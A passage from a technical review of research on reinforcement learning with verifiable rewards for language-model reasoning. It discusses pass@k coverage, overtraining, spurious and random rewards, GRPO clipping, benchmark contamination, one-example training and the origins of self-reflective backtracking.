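In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ samples has both a correct answer and a correct, complete chain of thought. They had a small reasoning model judge the hundreds of thousands of solutions and checked its reliability by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, one of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024.

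They also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that a fraction $p_c$ of the model's chains of thought are correct, that a correct chain leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and that a flawed one does so with a smaller probability $\beta$. With large groups of samples, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{correct chain: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed chain: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

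where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that 20% of chains are correct, and that correct chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. A correct chain then has an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36. Training makes good reasoning more common, even though the checker never looks at it.

The theorem is roughly correct, but it supports sharpening as much as any other explanation, because it describes how correct chains of reasoning that the model already writes become more frequent. It also assumes that, on every question, correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the right answer, but some flawed shortcuts reliably produce it too.

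The measurement is more of a challenge to Yue and colleagues. If the base model reaches correct answers to a problem only through bad reasoning, and the trained model has a valid solution, then training has added a problem that the model can solve. But the result comes from one pair of models and depends on how the judge treats untidy work. Base models often write rambling, badly formatted solutions, and a judge that requires complete reasoning may reject some whose argument is essentially right. Yue and colleagues found little difference between the models when they checked solutions by hand, while Wen and colleagues found a large difference using a machine judge. The teams used different models and standards, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. The evidence from programming is also mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead over its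 starting model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

### Gains hidden by losses

If pass@256 falls after training, the model has lost more problems than it has gained, but it may still have gained some. Suppose the made-up test had ten more problems, which the base model could never solve and the trained model solves in nine out of ten attempts. The trained model would cover 70 of the 110 problems and the base model about 99. The curves would still cross, and a reader who saw only the curves couldn't tell that the trained model had gained ten problems.

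Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training almost guarantees such losses. When a problem's success rate is $p$, raising $p$ a little improves its pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is one in 1,000 and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one in eight. Once the model solves a problem one time in eight, further training on that problem therefore does essentially nothing for pass@256. It still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can reduce coverage of other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. They conclude that when training draws eight samples per problem, every problem with even one correct sample is already saturated.

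This last step is too strong, because a model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 on a problem will occasionally produce a correct answer among eight, even though its pass@256 on that problem is only 23%. But the general argument holds for most problems a model practises on.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. The share of training spent on problems the model already solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% at the start to 64% by the end. Over the last three quarters of the training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

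Chen and colleagues then looked for hidden gains in the same run and found some, despite a net loss. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. *The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu and colleagues, had counted gains and losses in a similar way across several models, and it also generally found more losses than gains when both the base and trained models had many tries.

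Some apparent gains are also due to luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of producing no correct answers in 256 tries. Another 256 tries would then have a 40% chance of producing at least one, without any training. Counts of newly solved problems therefore mean little without subtracting the number that resampling the base model would produce.

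Reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model's coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the higher the success rate, the larger the drop.

Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1 and a right one +1, so a group of eight wrong answers still changes the model, which it would not under GRPO. Such a group has no correct solution to reinforce, so the update only pushes the model away from its failed answers. The wider coverage may therefore come from the model using skills it already had in more varied ways, which would be useful but would not be a new procedure.

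### Running out of tokens

A model also fails a problem if it reaches the length limit before giving an answer. This is a small concern for most of the base models in the original comparison, because their two printed AIME solutions are about 1,000 tokens long and the limit was 16,384. The limit matters much more when the starting model already writes long chains of thought, as it does in many recent training projects.

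*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares each of 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning model its training started from. To separate the effect of length from other effects, Yang splits the change in pass@1 into three parts: *finishing* (answering before the tokens run out), *reliability* (being right once finished) and *reach* (solving problems that the other model fails).

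A gain in score can be split between finishing more answers and getting more of the finished answers right (reliability). Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 52%. Finishing accounts for $0.30 \times 0.65$, or 19.5 points of the gain, and reliability for $0.50 \times 0.05$, or 2.5 points. The model mostly learned to stop in time, but someone who saw only the scores might think it had become much better at mathematics.

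Something close to this happened at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models did better with 4,000 tokens. The starting models scored 44% on these and the trained models 68%. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they reached 80%. For problems selected at the 8,000-token limit, the extra tokens closed most of the gap.

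In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model could finish almost every answer within the length limit used in training. In those 16, the gain was mostly in reliability, which rose on physics problems in every case.

Reach is the part that bears on new abilities. Yang drew eight answers per problem from each model and called a problem unsolved if the model finished all eight and got them all wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on problems the starting model left unsolved, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model left unsolved. Both scores are averaged over the whole test. The subtraction is meant to correct for luck, since chance should favor each model about equally often.

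Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, and it averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. In the raw counts from 5,400 comparisons on that set, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved 392 problems and only the starting model solved 457.

Yang also followed up 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, from models based on four starting points, the results were as follows:

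| What happened on checking | Cases |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved the problem when given 56 more samples | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when Yang generated the answers again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| A real difference in the physics remained | 3 |

Of the other 23, two held up. That leaves five out of 144, or 3.5%.

A small $k$ makes it easier for a trained model to look as if it has new abilities, because the base model can fail every attempt at a problem it sometimes solves. After eight failures, one can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 31%. Finding so few new abilities is therefore stronger evidence than one might expect from eight samples.

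Other features of the study could lead it to understate reach. All 20 starting models were already reasoning models, most of them distilled from stronger ones or tuned by their developers to think at length, so the study doesn't show what the first round of training adds to a raw base model. The main physics set also included only problems that another model of similar size could sometimes solve. This left less room for reach, although reach was still at most 1.8 points on a harder set without that filter. The definition of reach also excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. If those count as unsolved, reach rises to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model from an unusually long training run whose developers report new solutions. But the limit for that model was only 8,000 tokens, and the starting model may have been able to solve many of the extra problems with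 a higher limit.

Yang also examined the content of the solutions, which addresses the question more directly than counting solved problems. On 40 problems that the starting model got right in one to four of its eight tries, a language model compared a correct answer by the trained model with a wrong one by the starting model and identified the step that made the difference. In 12 cases, only the form of the answer or the grading differed. The other 28 produced 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's samples. In 17 cases, the step appeared even in samples that ended wrongly, because the model stated it but failed to carry it through. On these problems, training seems to have made the model better at carrying out steps it could already produce. However, the starting model sometimes solved these problems, so they are the ones where this result would be most expected.

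### Does the loss come from the reward or the algorithm?

In theory, rewarding correct answers need not cost a model any coverage, so something in the practical procedure must be causing the loss.

Switching between standard reinforcement learning algorithms makes little difference. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six of them, pass@256 on 821 new competition problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. But all six are policy-gradient methods, which sample answers from the current model and make the successful ones more likely, so the similar results could be due to the reward, the shared method, or both.

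The length of training mattered more. The same team followed GRPO for 450 steps:

| | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point, while the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points and lowered coverage by more than four. Coverage also fell on the training problems, so the loss isn't just a failure to generalise.

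The base model could solve about 69% of the problems when given many tries, so training could in principle have raised pass@1 from 10% to about 69% just by making occasional successes reliable. It achieved less than a third of that gain, so much more sharpening was still possible when coverage began to fall.

Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of eight improved coverage slightly, as we would expect if small groups were missing rare successes. But that run was also shorter, so part of the improvement may have come from less training. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the ideal formula, and Yue and colleagues do not explain it.

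The overtraining experiments are the best evidence that the reward alone can't be the cause of lost coverage. Chen and colleagues kept the same right-or-wrong reward and changed only which problems the model trained on, which turned the loss into a gain. They then built a method that estimates how much each problem could still add to coverage and directs training toward the problems that could add the most. On average, it beat the base model at every $k$ they tested, while standard methods fell behind at large $k$. The damage depends on how the algorithm allocates its updates, and much of it seems avoidable.

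The crossing curves are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't add new abilities, though they are often read that way. The trained model does lose coverage, but mostly because it practised easy problems for too long. The evidence against new abilities has to come from how rare gains are. The original study found only one newly solved programming problem, for example, and Yang's found five cases out of 144.

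### What pass@k can't measure

Pass@k measures whether at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, not how the model found it. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 tries by a lucky choice of method, and the trained model solves it every time by testing several methods in turn. Both get full credit at large $k$. The trained model could therefore use a new search procedure on every problem in a test without outscoring the base model at large $k$, as long as the base model could occasionally reach the same answers by other means.

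Repeated sampling also can't distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one. Yue and colleagues suggest that the size of the probability matters in practice, because training might find a solution that turns up once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries but would be unlikely to find one that turns up once in ten billion.

Comparing models at equal $k$ doesn't equalize compute either, because training often makes answers longer. Yang found that with a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its answers, while a version trained by reinforcement learning finished only 65%. If the trained model writes three times as much per answer, a fair comparison at equal compute would give the base model three times as many tries, and the curves would cross sooner.

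The choice of problems may matter most. The composition hypothesis predicts new coverage mainly on problems with many steps, but most school competition problems have short solutions. A base model that solves 10% of them on the first try will solve many of the rest within a few hundred tries. On those problems, the composition and sharpening hypotheses predict nearly the same curves.

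## Training with random, wrong or single-example rewards

Short competition problems do little to distinguish sharpening from composition, so some researchers have changed the reward instead of the test. If a model improves just as much when its answers are graded at random, it can't have improved by learning which answers were right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained on extra mathematics. They used GRPO with 16 answers per question and no penalty for drifting from the base model, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500. After 300 steps, it had gained the following:

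| Reward | An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | it matches the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches a wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

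Researchers call a reward *spurious* if it carries little or no information about correctness. Here, assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. The probability of a reward hardly mattered. Even when each answer had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, so that about one question per step affected the model, accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount.

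The results of rewarding wrong answers are easier to explain than those of rewarding at random. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and the model still had to finish a solution and state a readable result. Some of the "wrong" labels may also be right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a study that built labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

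### Other models and a low starting score

The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. Spurious rewards barely changed the OLMo models' performance, while true rewards improved it substantially. The Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks.

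The starting score of 49.4% also depends heavily on the prompt. When Shao and colleagues put "lorem ipsum" placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8%. Against that baseline, coin-toss rewards added only 2.0 points and true rewards added 9.7. The comparison is a little unfair because 68.8% was the best of five prompts, while the trained models used the default one. But a different prompt could clearly have recovered much of the reported gain.

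Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardised test results. Most of the papers had reported scores for their starting models that were much too low, and some trained models did worse than their starting models did when tested properly.

### A habit of writing code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write code when solving math problems helps explain the gains. In 65% of its answers to MATH500, it wrote a Python program and then generated the program's output itself, because it could not run code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

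If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by ten points, to about 59.5%. The shift therefore explains about half the improvement. Other habits probably contributed. For example, a reward for avoiding repeated text, with no check on the answer, also raised the model's scores.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of code directly. They made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. True rewards still helped, and so did the wrong-answer reward, though its gains were smaller on harder tests.

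True rewards also affected the model's code use differently. Before training, 325 of its 500 answers used code. After 150 steps, 410 did under random rewards, but only 237 did under true rewards. With true rewards, code use rose at first, then fell as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate.

### What follows from a coin toss

Suppose a faulty checker rewards wrong answers with probability $a$ and fails to reward correct ones with probability $b$. Correct answers then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$, so the reward favors correct answers by

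$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0.2 for one that reverses 40% of its verdicts, and 0 for a coin toss. A model can learn even from a weak signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the final MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Reversing them on half the questions stopped the model from learning.

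When $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information about which procedures are good, so the model can't learn a procedure from it. Any gain must come from the starting model's existing tendencies and how the update rule acts on them.

This argument covers only the gain under random rewards. It doesn't show that three quarters of the gain from true rewards has the same source, because the two kinds of training left the model with different habits. It also doesn't explain the remaining 7.7 points or the gains on harder tests. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, true rewards clearly did better, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

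True rewards should outperform random ones even if training only sharpens the base model, because sharpening also needs a reward that identifies the correct answers among the model's samples. The extra gain from true rewards therefore isn't evidence of a new search procedure either.

The small scale of these experiments also limits the conclusion. Nathan Lambert, a coauthor of the paper, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that academic projects use far less computing power for reinforcement learning than the leading companies do, and he expects larger runs to teach new behaviors.

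### How clipping could give noise a direction

Rewarding answers by coin toss should have no average effect on any token's probability, because each answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, whatever it contains. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance.

Clipping matters because the program makes several updates from one batch of samples. It draws 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 questions, and then updates the model eight times, using 128 answers each time. For every token, it calculates the ratio $\rho$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the answer was sampled. Ignoring the averaging, it then tries to increase

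$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

At the first update, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The ratios then drift as the model changes. Once a token's ratio is above 1.2, a coin flip of heads doesn't raise the token's probability further, because the advantage is positive and the clipped value is constant. Tails still lowers the probability, so the average effect is to lower it. Below 0.8 the opposite happens, and the average effect is to raise it. Between the two limits, the effects of heads and tails still cancel on average.

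Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't cross its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only push its probability up, after a fall. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses its limit at 0.024, so it quickly loses any chance gain. Over hundreds of steps, the model should do more of whatever it already did most often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that meant writing code, which happened to make it more accurate.

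To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards produced a reliable gain with clipping, but not with any of these three methods. When they simply turned clipping off, though, results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The other two methods made only one update per batch, so the model was updated an eighth as often.

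Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and it mainly made the model's outputs less varied.

They also calculated that the typical size of the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times that of the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because under random rewards the larger part keeps changing direction, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would catch up after about $17^2$, or 289, updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates.

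The training runs are more convincing because they show that a model can improve under random rewards without clipping. They don't rule out that clipping contributed to the original result, and Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026.

### Memorised test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

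This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH500. To test whether memorisation also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, beyond what the team took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged the model.

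They conclude that the gains from spurious rewards come mainly from contaminated test data. But the new problems also differ from MATH500 in being pure calculation, with no word problem to interpret, so a habit that helps with competition questions may not help with them.

The model may also have memorised methods for familiar types of question, not just exact answers. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but stopped writing code when they reworded the questions. Interconnects suggests that Alibaba may have trained it on questions with the same wording but different numbers. If so, a spurious reward could make the model use the methods it learned from those questions more often.

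*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorization inside the network. The study compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, focusing on problems that only the trained version got right. Yan, Li and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked how often the original then answered correctly.

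Copying activity from the feed-forward blocks, which researchers think store much of a model's factual knowledge, worked better than copying from the attention blocks. Copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20 and much less well from layer 21. Llama showed no similar pattern. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower the Qwen model's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

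These interventions show that the neurons affect the scores, but not that they retrieve memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, although some of those changes could have come from the model writing more code. Accuracy also rose slightly on the test they considered clean, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

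### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, that strong models lose less from random rewards. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, a perfect checker gives those answers a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$ before dividing by the standard deviation. If a coin toss decides the rewards, their total advantage averages zero, so the expected loss is that whole amount. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

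This helps explain why training is steadier for models that are usually right, but not why they improve, because the expected advantage of a correct answer is zero however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so the formula alone doesn't favor strong models over weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model has fewer wrong answers to reward by mistake, but this doesn't change the expected advantage of a correct answer.

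Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and its MATH500 score improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, the score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed when training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, although it had probably seen the test too.

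Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against the memorisation account. But they describe both the distilled model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH500, so its gain could still involve memorisation. In the original experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under random rewards, though more slowly.

### Random rewards as a probe of the starting model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to measure how much ability a model has but doesn't normally show, since these rewards contain no information about correctness. They tested OLMo 2 at different points in its training on newly generated arithmetic word problems that it could not have memorised.

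They compared two versions of the model, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from just after the start of *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the team assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on each set, using the same rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of version and set.

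| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Both versions trained on the same lucky successes, so rewarding correct answers by luck can't explain the difference. The model's state must also matter.

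However, the best scores exaggerate the typical gain. When the later version trained on the earlier version's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, but the average over 16 runs was only 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The gains in the last row are spread more widely across runs, since the average there would still be about 12 points without the best run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could recall, so the training seems to have strengthened a general way of responding to the instruction.

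Training with random rewards produces random variation between runs. Picking the run with the best test score then brings back information about correctness, because scoring the test requires the right answers. The best runs therefore show what random updates can occasionally uncover, but not what random rewards usually achieve.

The team found three stages in OLMo 2's pretraining. Early versions barely improved even with true rewards. Later ones improved with true rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after mid-training began, and only in some runs. A model's score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two versions that scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

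### Training on one example

Researchers can also keep the reward accurate but train the model on very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated 128 times in each batch, with eight answers per copy. Their best example raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost identical results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

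The examples didn't need to be difficult. One asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, and the base model could usually do everything except calculate the cube root of 2,048 at the end. It gave the correct value, about 12.70, in 57.8% of its samples and the answer key's value, 12.8, in only 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded a slightly wrong cube root, but the model still became much better at other problems.

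Almost every example the team tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a single example also improved performance on areas of mathematics it didn't cover and on multiple-choice science questions. The training probably helped the model make better use of what it had already learned, rather than teaching it new mathematics.

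Test accuracy kept rising after the model had learned to solve its one training problem. Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the average over the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the best example, the test average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Eventually, the model's solutions to the training problem became long stretches of multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

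Near-perfect accuracy doesn't stop learning completely. If each answer is correct 99% of the time, 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain at least one failure. With 128 groups per step, about ten would continue to change the model. Wang and colleagues also found that adding a small bonus for varied output improved the results further.

The bonus may explain some disagreement between studies. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-example method without it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.2% for the version Wang and colleagues released. Shao and colleagues also found the method rarely helped models outside the Qwen family, although Wang and colleagues reported gains for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

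Formatting accounts for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that some examples may have helped mainly by correcting how the base model presented its answers, and that better formatting also explained a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems. Training on the sail problem brought further gains that formatting didn't explain. In another test, they removed the reward for correctness and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only the bonus for variety. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, to 63.4%, about ten points below the best result with one example.

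## Tracing backtracking and self-checking to their source

About half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards came from writing code more often, which it already did before the training. Backtracking may also be a behavior that base models already have and reinforcement learning makes more frequent. A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning in its chain of thought and tries another, often after checking its work. This looks more like search than anything else reasoning models write, so it matters whether base models did it before any reinforcement learning.

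### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from partway through R1-Zero's training, when the model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. *DeepSeek-R1* presented this as a sign that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced strategies without anyone teaching them.

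DeepSeek's example is less impressive than its fame suggests because the model repeats its earlier steps after the interruption, squaring both sides and isolating the inner root again. DeepSeek printed only part of the solution, and the excerpt ends before the model does anything new.

The team also tracked ten reflective words chosen by three people, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team doubled the length limit at about the same time, which may explain part of the spike. Answers also grew much longer over the run, and longer answers contain more of most words, especially "but" and "however", which were also on the list.

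The growth in length may be partly a side effect of how GRPO weights answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives −0.00116 when the answer is 500 tokens long, but −0.000116 when it is 5,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned about as well as before.

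### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also tested R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave it 500 questions from the MATH dataset, using DeepSeek's own prompt, and checked its answers for self-reflection with both a keyword search and a language model, finding a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. In another, it wrote "Aha!" on finding a trigonometric identity. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but the base model clearly did so already.

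*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for the origin of self-checking earlier still, during pretraining. The researchers tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2 models from different points in pretraining on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. For each problem, they gave the model a chain of thought with a planted error that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. When the researchers used the models' own mistakes instead, the model recovered from at least one in 154 of the 240 combinations.

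The trend is better evidence than a result of "at least one", which is easy to reach when some of the sets contain thousands of problems. Accuracy after a planted error rose with the amount of pretraining, and its average correlation with the logarithm of computing power was 0.76. The correlation was much weaker on most sets when the mistakes were the models' own. The models still became steadily more likely to state that something was wrong, so they seem to have learned to notice their errors before they learned to fix them.

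"Wait," is also a strong hint that there is an error to find. On one set of word problems, the researchers compared it with no hint at all and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Later snapshots did better even with no hint, though usually without mentioning the error. Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed a simple mixture:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

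Here $e$ is how often the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is how often it gets the answer right with no hint and no mention of an error. With invented values of 40%, 60% and 20%, accuracy would be $0.24 + 0.12$, or 36%. "Wait," helps to the extent that it makes the model acknowledge the error. One weakness of the study is that it counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty working and solved the problem from scratch.

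Neither study shows how reinforcement learning affects a habit the base model already has. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber*, using models whose training data they controlled completely. They pretrained small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of worked solutions, each in its own recognisable format. Two used different styles of code and one used ordinary language. They then applied outcome-based reinforcement learning on primary-school word problems and tracked which format the models used.

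In nearly every run, the model settled on a single format, usually within one pass through the training questions, and accuracy rose most during the switch. The final format was usually, but not always, the one in which the model had been most accurate. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and training moved it to the less common one. When the pretraining data contained twice as much of the more common format, the starting mix was similar, but training moved the model to the more common format instead. That format was the less accurate of the two, and the model's accuracy suffered. The 1-billion-parameter model ended up using ordinary language, even though that was its rarest format at the start and not its most accurate.

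These experiments used tiny models and tracked output formats rather than backtracking. They still show that a sudden change in how a model writes, along with a jump in accuracy, can come entirely from selecting among styles it learned in pretraining. They also show that the base model's most common output isn't enough to predict which style will dominate after training.

### Why Qwen improved at Countdown and Llama stalled

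If training selects among existing habits, a model without the useful ones should improve less. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using Countdown, the number puzzle that Setlur and colleagues also used. They trained two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. At about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

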